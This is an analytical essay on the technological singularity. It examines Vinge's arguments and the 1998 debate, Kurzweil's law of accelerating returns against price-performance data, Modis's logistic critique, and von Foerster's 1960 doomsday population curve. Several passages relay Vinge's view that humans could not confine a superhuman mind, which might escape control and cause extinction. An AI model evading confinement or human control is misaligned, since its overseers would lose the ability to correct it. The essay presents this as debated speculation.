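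Vinge's *Omni* article of January 1983 was about 900 words long. His list of his nonfiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, he complained that the singularity made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author would need a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

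Vinge wrote about the singularity without describing it in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Some people have shut themselves inside "bobbles", sealed spheres in which no time passes. When they come out, everyone else has vanished, and most of the book takes place about fifty million years from now. The people who entered their bobbles last own far more powerful machines than those who entered a few decades earlier, so readers can see that progress was accelerating until the disappearance. The characters argue about whether humanity died or turned into something else, and Vinge never settles the question.

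Writers cannot imagine superhuman minds from the inside, but this is only modest evidence about the future. It does not establish whether or when anyone will build such a mind.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge made that case in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version, titled *Technological Singularity*, that winter (Vinge, 1993).

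Vinge began with his four routes to superhuman intelligence, through AI, networks, interfaces and biology. He thought having several routes was a reason for confidence, since one might succeed where another failed. But by his own account, the first three depend on better computer hardware, so all three would be blocked if hardware stopped improving. He later added a fifth route, "Digital Gaia", in which the tiny processors inside everyday objects connect and the physical world itself seems to wake up.

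Vinge then argued, by comparison with evolution, that progress would speed up enormously. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each variation on living creatures. People can imagine what would happen if they did something, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that simulated actions this way much faster than we do would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals.

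The comparison usefully explains where the speed comes from, but a simulation only helps when someone already knows enough to build it. Nobody can discover an unknown side effect of a drug by thinking harder about a model that leaves it out, and a trial on patients takes as long as their bodies take to respond. The philosopher Max More similarly objected in 1998 that very fast thinkers would still have to wait for their experiments and for slower people. He was taking part in a debate about Vinge's ideas organised by the economist Robin Hanson. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) reports that he invited 34 people to comment and that 13 did.

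Vinge thought the quality of a mind mattered more than its speed. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that merely runs faster. At a million times human speed, such a mind would live through about 19,000 years in a week. "Strong superhumanity" means a mind that is better in kind. To explain the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he expected such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He thought the best guesses about life after the singularity would come from thinking about such minds.

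Vinge's example of a sped-up dog exaggerates the difference between a faster mind and a better one. Extra time does little for a dog because it cannot write anything down or build on what other dogs have worked out. Humans can do both, and in the last thousand years they went from the abacus to the computer without any improvement in their brains. Vinge partly accepted this in a September 1998 message about uploads, or human minds copied into software. He wrote that speeding up uploads would not make them much greater within themselves, but that people outside would still be dealing with a form of superhumanity.

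He also argued that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. He thought this would be true even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but it is weaker against an agreement that all the competitors can check, because a country that holds back then loses nothing to the others. Vinge assumed that no such agreement would last. In his replies to the 1998 commentators, he sketched a story in which two countries race for superhuman intelligence, each convinced that the first to get there wins for good, and take very big risks in the final hours. He thought such a race might end in extinction.

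Even so, he did not think people were helpless. He compared them to someone who sets off an avalanche and may influence where it goes, but cannot be sure which nudge is right.

### What Vinge changed

Vinge tied the singularity to the creation of a superhuman mind, whereas Ulam's obituary of von Neumann tied it to the general speed of technical progress. Without such a mind, Vinge thought, faster progress would only produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His version is easier to test, because people can at least argue about whether a particular machine is smarter than they are, while nobody can say how fast technology must move to count as a singularity in the obituary's sense.

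Vinge took the runaway process from Good but rejected his hope of putting it to use. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison overlooks that people, unlike rabbits, would design the more intelligent mind and have some say in its goals. In 1959 Good had recommended using that chance. Vinge had little faith in such control and doubted that people could confine a superhuman mind. He thought physical extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome, because larger minds might keep human-like ones as components, each devoted to a single narrow task.

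### Does a smarter mind make the future unpredictable?

Vinge liked to explain the event horizon by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain into the twenty-first century, someone could explain our world to him in a day or two, and he would probably enjoy it, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that once superhuman minds exist, we will be in the goldfish's position.

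The example treats understanding and prediction as the same thing. Meteorologists understand the weather well but cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next year. An airline passenger who has no idea how to fly can still predict that the plane will land in Lisbon, because she knows where the pilot is trying to go and trusts the pilot's skill.

A smarter agent's methods are harder to predict, but whether the outcome is also harder to predict depends on what we know about its aims. Deep Blue's opponent can expect to lose because the rules of chess fix the machine's aim. Greater skill makes this result easier to predict, since a game between two beginners could go either way. We could predict much less about a superhuman mind whose aims nobody knows, but the difficulty would come from not knowing the aims, and a powerful but unintelligent agent with unknown aims would be just as hard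 to predict.

In the 1998 debate, Bostrom argued that people would build the first such minds and could therefore influence their values, and that those values would be the best guide to what the minds did next. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that any mind must obey physical limits such as the speed of light, so we can rule out some futures. Hanson thought that the goldfish fails to understand people because it cannot think abstractly at all. He argued that because people can, someone could explain a higher mind to them at least in general terms, though perhaps slowly.

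Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he now defended a milder one, that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He had also come to find a tamer picture plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person but gets answers from extraordinarily good intuition, much as our own minds work mostly unconsciously.

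Hanson concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but he was not pleased with the meaning that remained. In a message quoted in Lorrey (1998), *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, Hanson wrote that Vinge seemed to mean just "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

That is a little unfair, because even the milder claim implies that we should expect to be bad at foreseeing what a superhuman mind will invent and how it will reach its goals. We may be better at predicting the limits it faces and, if we know what it wants, the outcome. This version fits Vinge's own practice, since he kept writing scenarios about superhuman minds. He said that if the change came gradually, thinking about them would be "a matter of life and death".

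A friend of Vinge's who worked in robotics told him that the future would still be intelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and that he intended to ride it. This answer only helps people who can raise their own intelligence along with the machines'.

### Fiction after Vinge

Vinge told Blaschke in a 2003 interview that readers can often spot the device that keeps the background of realistic science fiction intelligible. Superhuman minds may not have appeared yet, or something may keep them out of the story. His own best-known device is in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the laws of nature vary across the galaxy. Near the centre, even human-level thought is impossible. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where people can think but superhuman minds and faster-than-light ships cannot exist. Such ships work further out, and in the outermost region, the Transcend, a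 civilisation can pass through a singularity. Vinge called these varying laws a "magical assumption". They let him put a space adventure and a singularity in the same universe, though he believed that with real technology the singularity would come first and make the space adventure impossible to write.

The British novelist Charles Stross did without such a barrier. His *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through the singularity, from the early twenty-first century onward. Their descendants and their software take apart the inner planets to build computers, and run an economy in which unmodified people cannot take part. In *Lightspeed*, Vinge called the novel probably the most courageous walk into the singularity anyone had written. He added that by the time the story reached the 2070s, Stross was no longer seriously claiming that such a world would be like this.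 Stross keeps the story readable by staying with roughly human-scale characters, who understand less and less of what surrounds them.

Other writers were less respectful. In 1994 a contributor to the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* described excited talk about the singularity as a symptom of illness. In a 2004 talk called "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole", the American novelist Bruce Sterling treated runaway technology both as a real threat worth reducing and as "a fond fantasy worth cruel dismemberment", according to the Long Now Foundation (2004), which hosted the talk.

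In the 1998 debate, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected on mathematical grounds that a simple "resistive term" can remove any singularity, and that in practice such a term is always present. In the hyperbolic equation dx/dt = x², for example, subtracting a resistance of x³/1,000 from the growth rate makes almost no difference while x is small, but it stops growth completely at x = 1,000, so x never becomes infinite. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and said he had never claimed otherwise. Benford's objection therefore applies to the mathematical picture but largely doesn't affect Vinge's argument, which needs only a mind well above ours and would be defeated by a ceiling only if it were too low for such a mind to exist.

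### Signs that it is coming, and signs that it isn't

In 1993 Vinge described some signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until it caused lasting unemployment. Radical ideas would spread faster and soon become commonplace, and the difficulty that had troubled science-fiction writers would reach other creative fields. The singularity would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it.

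These are rather weak tests, since ordinary progress could satisfy most of them. In 1998 he offered a more specific one. He would bet against a singularity if programmers kept designing software step by step, but he thought one was likely if the most powerful systems came from unpredictable methods resembling biology and, within ten or fifteen years, were best described in terms of animals. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, fit that description fairly well, though they became dominant at the late end of his range.

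Vinge also asked what people would see if the singularity was not coming. In August 1992 he had followed a workshop on how to build a thinking machine, where participants disagreed about the computing power of the brain. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap closes in about 20 years and the second in about 66. In the second case, Vinge thought, engineers might never close the gap. Chips would become too complicated for people to design without smarter tools, and performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

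By 1998 Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. He proposed, half seriously, that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. By that rule, going from a thousand units of computing power to a million doubles the effectiveness, and doubling it again takes a trillion. When he ranked the possible futures that September, he put a very sudden singularity first. He put no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage such complexity.

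In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk on the possibility that the singularity would not happen. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), his notes for the talk, describes a scenario in which large software projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Customers then see no point in buying faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and research on new materials declines for lack of better computers. Moore's law ends without reaching a physical barrier. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined old enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around their care homes, asking where the singularity had gone.

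Vinge sketched three futures that might follow. The first is a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, which could destroy civilisation in an afternoon. The second is a golden age in which the population shrinks peacefully and everyone lives well for thousands of years. In the third, the Wheel of Time, civilisation keeps collapsing and recovering. He feared the third was much more plausible than the golden age. He had already written a novel with such a background, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), set thousands of years after progress in computing has levelled off. He told the newsletter Prometheus (1999) that its world was "about as good as things could get" in that case.

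Vinge said in the talk that he still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. He gave it because long-term planning could matter a great deal if a singularity isn't near, though it makes little sense if one is. His main recommendation was to found self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth, which would protect humanity against a disaster on one planet and give people more than one history to learn from. He pointed out that nobody can measure the risk of a nuclear standoff by watching a single civilisation, because measuring a risk takes many cases, as when doctors follow thousands of patients to learn the risk of a diet.

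## What is Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and do his data support it?

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns states that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Vinge had used the steady improvement of computer hardware to estimate when the singularity would start. Kurzweil charted similar data and extended the curve to predict dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and a billionfold increase in our effective intelligence by 2045 as we merge with machines. His data support the law well for the price of computing in the twentieth century. Computing has since fallen behind his curve, and we can learn very little about intelligence from the curve in any case.

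Kurzweil developed the forecast over more than thirty years. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) contained his early predictions, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) set out the law, and a 2001 essay derived it mathematically. *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the dates of 2029 and 2045.

The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a similar curve before Kurzweil in *Mind Children* (1988), charting how much computing power a dollar had bought since the days of mechanical calculators. He estimated that matching a human brain would take ten trillion calculations per second, and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed by 2030.

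### How one technology leads to the next

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, he argues, the methods produced at one stage help create the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, when Kurzweil contributed to Edge's *What's Your Law?*, they were using computers to work out many details of the next generation. He also argues that as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.

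Any single approach, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows a logistic curve, or S-curve. A new paradigm then takes over and growth continues. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

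A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each new paradigm arrives soon enough and raises the ceiling far enough. Suppose that a new paradigm arrives every ten years and that each levels off at ten times the ceiling of the one before. Capability then grows tenfold per decade, and the chain looks roughly exponential. If the next paradigm arrives twenty years late, or only doubles the ceiling, growth slows even though one S-curve still follows another. Kurzweil's main evidence that successors will arrive on time and be good enough is that this has happened four times in computing, which is a reason to expect a fifth but a small sample.

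Kurzweil accepts that growth can run out of resources, as when rabbits reached Australia and multiplied until food and space ran short. He thinks technology is different because its main resources are better tools and human ingenuity, which he considers "relatively unbounded". He puts the physical limits of computing a couple of centuries away.

### Deriving the curve

Kurzweil's derivation has two main quantities. V is computing power per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

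- V = c1·W
- dW/dt = c2·V

Here c1 and c2 are constants. Replacing V with c1·W gives dW/dt = c1·c2·W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to its own size, which is exponential growth:

- W = W0·e^(c1·c2·t)

Computing power, being proportional to knowledge, grows exponentially too.

This wasn't enough to fit his data. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that even the growth rate was rising. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He therefore added N, the amount that people spend on computing, and assumed that it also grows exponentially:

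- N = c3·e^(c4·t)
- dW/dt = c2·N·V = c1·c2·c3·e^(c4·t)·W

The solution has an exponential inside an exponential:

- W = W0·exp[(c1·c2·c3/c4)·e^(c4·t)]

This is a double exponential. For example, if computing power doubles every four years at the start and spending doubles every twenty years, then after twenty years computing power doubles about every two years, and after forty years about every year.

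The solution appears in this form in the appendix to Kurzweil (2005), *The Singularity Is Near*. The 2001 essay gave a different formula, (C3^(C6·t))^(C7·t), and also called it a double exponential. It is not one, because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. The formula simplifies to C3^(C6·C7·t²), whose growth rate rises linearly. The equations for V, W and N were the same, so the mistake was in solving them.

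The bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for W, and the result depends heavily on how W relates to V. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had already tried several relationships using the same two letters. If each new idea multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W, and computers produce all new knowledge, V becomes infinite at a finite date. If V = W, V grows only exponentially. If V = W², which Moravec explained by supposing that the number of computers also grows with knowledge, V again becomes infinite at a finite date.

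The derivation can just as easily give slower growth. If computing power rises only with the square root of knowledge, it grows linearly. Moravec suggested that returns might diminish in this way because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. Kurzweil called his own assumption, that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = c1·W), conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. He also considered equations that give infinite knowledge, but found that hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and thought the data fitted a double exponential. Since the derivation can produce almost any curve, support for the law has to come from the data.

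Good data exist for the price of computing but not for progress in general. Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. We can reproduce his figure by counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises continuously instead, the total is about 14,800. We can't check either total, because there is no way to measure how many years of progress a decade contained.

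### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

Here are some of the values it gives:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 |
| 1950 | 1.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

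In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In his 2005 book he used 10^16, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and about 10^19 for a simulation that also captured the important details of every neuron and connection.

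Going from 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000 to 10^16 requires a four-million-fold increase, or about 22 doublings. At roughly one doubling a year, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain in about 2023.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power has little effect on the date predicted by this curve. Kurzweil calculated that the date moves by only about nine years if the brain needs a thousand times more computing power, and by seventeen if it needs a million times more. But this assumes that the doublings come ever faster. If computing power doubled every two years, the delays would be about twenty and forty years.

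The 2029 date falls several years after the lines cross and the hardware becomes cheap. It also requires software, which Kurzweil expected to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) estimated that this work would take about twenty years. The date therefore depends at least as much on a forecast about neuroscience as on the price of computing.

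The date of 2045 comes from comparing computers with humanity as a whole. Kurzweil counts ten billion people, whose brains together do 10^26 calculations per second. If $1,000 buys that much computing power and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, the computers built in that year are a billion times as powerful as all human brains. But the appendix to the same book gives 2049 as the year when $1,000 buys this much, and the formula gives a ratio of only about 24 million for 2045.

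A four-year difference is small in such a long forecast, and the choice of a billion as the threshold matters more. The same trillion dollars would buy new computers equal to all human brains in about 2026, a million times as powerful in about 2042 and a billion times as powerful in about 2049. The curve has no feature that identifies any of these ratios as the point where human history changes.

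### What $1,000 has bought since

Kurzweil's law requires the computing power a dollar buys to double at ever shorter intervals. Computing has kept getting cheaper, but the doublings have not sped up. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors, the chips that now do most AI work, released between 2006 and 2021. Calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate they increase about 70 times in fifteen years, whereas Kurzweil's formula gives an increase of more than 20,000 times.

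Kurzweil's formula gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, can do about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit calculations per second, or about 5 × 10^13 for $1,000. It does roughly eight times as many of the simpler 8-bit calculations, which are good enough for many AI programs, or about 4 × 10^14 for $1,000. The card fell short by a factor of between 24 and 190, which put it about four to seven years behind his formula. Adjusting for inflation reduces the shortfall somewhat, since $1,000 in 2000 was worth about $1,700 in 2022.

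The next card in the series, the RTX 5090, came out in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and does about 105 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. That is almost exactly as many per dollar as the previous card, over a period in which the formula predicts nearly a sixfold gain. Two products are too few to establish a trend, but this is the result we would expect if the acceleration had stopped.

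Kurzweil can still claim partial success. By 2006 he was estimating the brain's capacity at 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second, and the 2022 card already exceeds the lower figure if we count 8-bit calculations. If the price-performance of graphics cards keeps doubling every two and a half years, $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second between about 2034 and 2042, depending on which kind of calculation we count. Growth has remained exponential, but it has not followed the double exponential on which he based the later dates.

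### Do the milestones point to a date?

Kurzweil's other well-known chart plots major events in the history of life, from the first cells to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to a few decades.

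The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen milestones that fit the trend. The chart treats the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as successive innovations, but one could list a similar series of steps leading to cows. Kurzweil had already addressed this charge in his 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists of major events by different authors, which show much the same line. Most of the lists had been collected by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* describes how Modis combined twelve other sources with a list of his own.

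The fifteen lists make it unlikely that Kurzweil picked the events to suit his argument, but their authors may all share a bias. All of them were modern people writing about human origins, and people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past.

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be coming about a week apart. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that such a chart always puts the singularity near the time it is drawn, so if Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800.

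Suppose that two people, one in 1800 and one in 2026, each list one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago and so on:

| Age of the event | Time to the next event | List made in 1800 | List made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 9,000 years | 8201 BC | 7975 BC |
| 1,000 years | 900 years | 800 | 1026 |
| 100 years | 90 years | 1700 | 1926 |
| 10 years | 9 years | 1790 | 2016 |

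The two lists have no event in common, yet they give exactly the same straight line. Extending either list gives gaps of 0.9 years, then about a month, then about three days, with infinitely many events before the day its author plotted it. This growth is hyperbolic, not exponential as Kelly called it, because exponential growth gives a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Kelly's argument still holds. In 1909 Henry Adams, whose phases of history also kept getting shorter, calculated that the sequence would end in 1921.

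If events were really converging on a fixed date, a chart drawn well before that date would bend away from a straight line. For example, if events fell 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2045, someone drawing the chart in 1800 would know of only the first two, and nothing comparable would have happened for 755 years. Lists made in 1800 could therefore help to settle whether the convergence is real, which fifteen modern lists cannot do.

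Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because one cannot extend a line this way when time is on a logarithmic axis. He wrote that these charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated. This answers Drum, but it also means the milestones do not support 2045 or any other date.

### Knees and ceilings

Kurzweil often writes about the "knee" of an exponential curve, the stage at which growth starts to look explosive. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and others have objected that an exponential has no knee. If something doubles every year, the line on a ten-year chart seems to turn upward around year seven. On a twenty-year chart, the first ten years look flat and the line seems to turn upward around year seventeen.

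In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argued that its effect on us changes. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, but everyone noticed when the internet later grew from 10 million to 80 million. This is a fair answer, and it means that a turning point has to come from something outside the curve, such as the number of people who might use a network or the computing power of a brain.

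Modis argues that we can estimate from the knee how much growth is left. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he holds that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of a logistic curve, and that the knee can come no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. At that point, the logistic curve has fallen 13% below the exponential it first resembled. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that only about a tenfold increase remains after the knee.

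Modis is right that growth must eventually level off, and Kurzweil agrees. But the tenfold limit assumes that growth starts to look explosive only when the ceiling is close. As Hofstadter's objection implies, the point where growth starts to look explosive depends on how much of the curve we chart. Someone who saw a knee in computing in 1950 and applied the rule would have expected another tenfold increase, but by Kurzweil's formula, computing power per dollar grew about two billionfold over the next fifty years. Modis and Kurzweil disagree about how far away the ceiling is, and we can't determine that from the shape of the curve so far.

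In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis also tested the idea of acceleration against later events. An exponential trend in his milestones predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he reports that none appeared. If the gaps had kept shrinking in the same proportion, infinitely many milestones would have followed by about 2020. His logistic curve predicts the next milestone in about 2033, which could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

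The pile-up of milestones predicted for 2020 clearly did not happen, so the test counts against the steepest version of the trend. The test is weaker evidence that nothing important happened in 2008, 2015 or 2018. An admirer of Kurzweil could nominate the smartphone or the rise of neural networks, because there is no agreed rule for what counts as a milestone on the scale of the first cells. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis complained that Kurzweil's book lacked precise definitions and estimates of error, but Modis's own milestones have some of the same problems.

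### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked the forecast in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045, because brain science would have to speed up enormously.

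Instead, they expected it to meet what they called a complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so the brain becomes harder to understand as they learn more.

In Kurzweil's first derivation, knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional to W, because better tools speed up discovery. Suppose that each new discovery also takes more work, in proportion to how much people already know. The two effects then cancel and dW/dt becomes constant, so knowledge grows only linearly, as does computing power, which is proportional to it.

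Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book. His main answer to the complexity of the brain, which he had also used in 2006, was that the brain's design is in the genome, which is so repetitive that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. He concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain appears. On software, he cited a report to the White House in which a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

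The size of the genome does limit how complicated the brain's design can be, but a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. A few lines of code can generate patterns that nobody can predict without running the program, and a genome also needs a living cell to read it. When Myers accused Kurzweil in 2010 of planning to work out the brain from the genome, Kurzweil denied it. According to Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, he said that understanding would come from many kinds of study, including brain scans and work on single neurons. That is a sensible research programme, but it means we can't use the genome's length to estimate how many years the work will take. The planning problem has a different weakness as evidence. People already knew exactly what a correct answer to it would look like, whereas much of the difficulty with human-level intelligence was in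 finding out what program to write.

AI has mostly advanced without a detailed map of the brain. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data. Allen and Greaves had listed building AI from scratch as a possibility, so their doubts about brain science, even if correct, did not rule out rapid progress. Kurzweil had called reverse-engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario" for mastering the software of intelligence. But in the same essay he also expected that people would train large neural networks and that computers would learn by reading the world's literature, which was closer to what happened.

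### Computing power is not intelligence

Cheap computing helped make those networks possible, so the price curve is relevant to AI. But V in Kurzweil's equations is only the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. He wrote in 2001 that enough hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. Yet he describes the billionfold increase he predicts for 2045 as an increase in intelligence, although it is a ratio of calculations per second.

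We can't infer gains in intelligence from the falling price of computing without knowing how much more a mind can do with more computing power, and the price curve doesn't show this. Under Vinge's half-serious logarithmic rule for software, for example, a billionfold increase in computing power, from 10^16 to 10^25 calculations per second, makes a system only about 56% more effective.

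## Do population and economic growth point to a date?

Population and economic output should give a better test than Kurzweil's milestones, because people can measure them. For most of the last ten thousand years both grew faster as they grew larger, and curves fitted to them become infinite in the first half of this century. Population has already stopped following its curve. The output curve, which becomes infinite in about 2047, has been drifting away from the real figures since 1990. But economists have a serious argument that AI could restore the earlier acceleration.

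### The curve that ended on 13 November 2026

In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, which gives logistic growth. Von Foerster's group argued that people are different. They communicate, so they can form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition may do better. The group therefore let the growth rate rise with some power of the population N:

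- dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best value of k was 0.99, which makes the exponent almost exactly 2 and the curve a hyperbola. With t as the year, the solution is

- N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula missed the estimates by only about 7% on average. The end date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so Friday the thirteenth was a joke. The calculation behind it was real, and here it is beside the United Nations' later estimates:

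| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

The formula gives 179 billion people a year before the end date. On the end date, there were about 8.3 billion, and the population was growing by a little over 0.8% a year.

The population seemed to fit the formula for a surprisingly long time. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994, as Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. But the growth rate had fallen below the formula's in the mid-1970s. The formula's rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 2.1% in 1980 and 14% in 2020. The real rate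 peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and was about 1% in 2020. The population had grown so fast in the 1960s that the curve took twenty years to catch up.

The fit failed because people had fewer children, as von Foerster's group had roughly recommended. They thought that technology would keep feeding everyone and that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They therefore wanted a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to bring families down to just over two children, cutting the birth rate by about half. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), although nobody created a worldwide peoplo-stat. The United Nations expects the population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

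*End of the world in 2026?*, which includes an interactive version of the model, reports that the same type of curve fits reasonably well with doomsday moved to about 2100 and k set to 1.17. This should make us wary of the original margin of error, which covered scatter in the estimates but not the possibility that the population would stop following the same equation.

### More people, more ideas

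Von Foerster's group had only a loose story about coalitions to explain why growth should speed up. The economist Michael Kremer gave a proper mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It has three steps:

1. For most of history, better technology produced more people instead of richer ones. When harvests improved, more children survived, until income per person was back near subsistence. The level of technology therefore set the size of the population.
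2. Everyone has some small chance of inventing something, and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast.
3. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population follows technology, then the growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is the hyperbolic equation.

Kremer tested the theory on regions that lost contact with one another when the sea rose at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most land and people, had about five inhabitants per square kilometre. The Americas had about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The theory predicts this order, but three or four regions are a tiny sample, and they also differed in which plants and animals people could farm.

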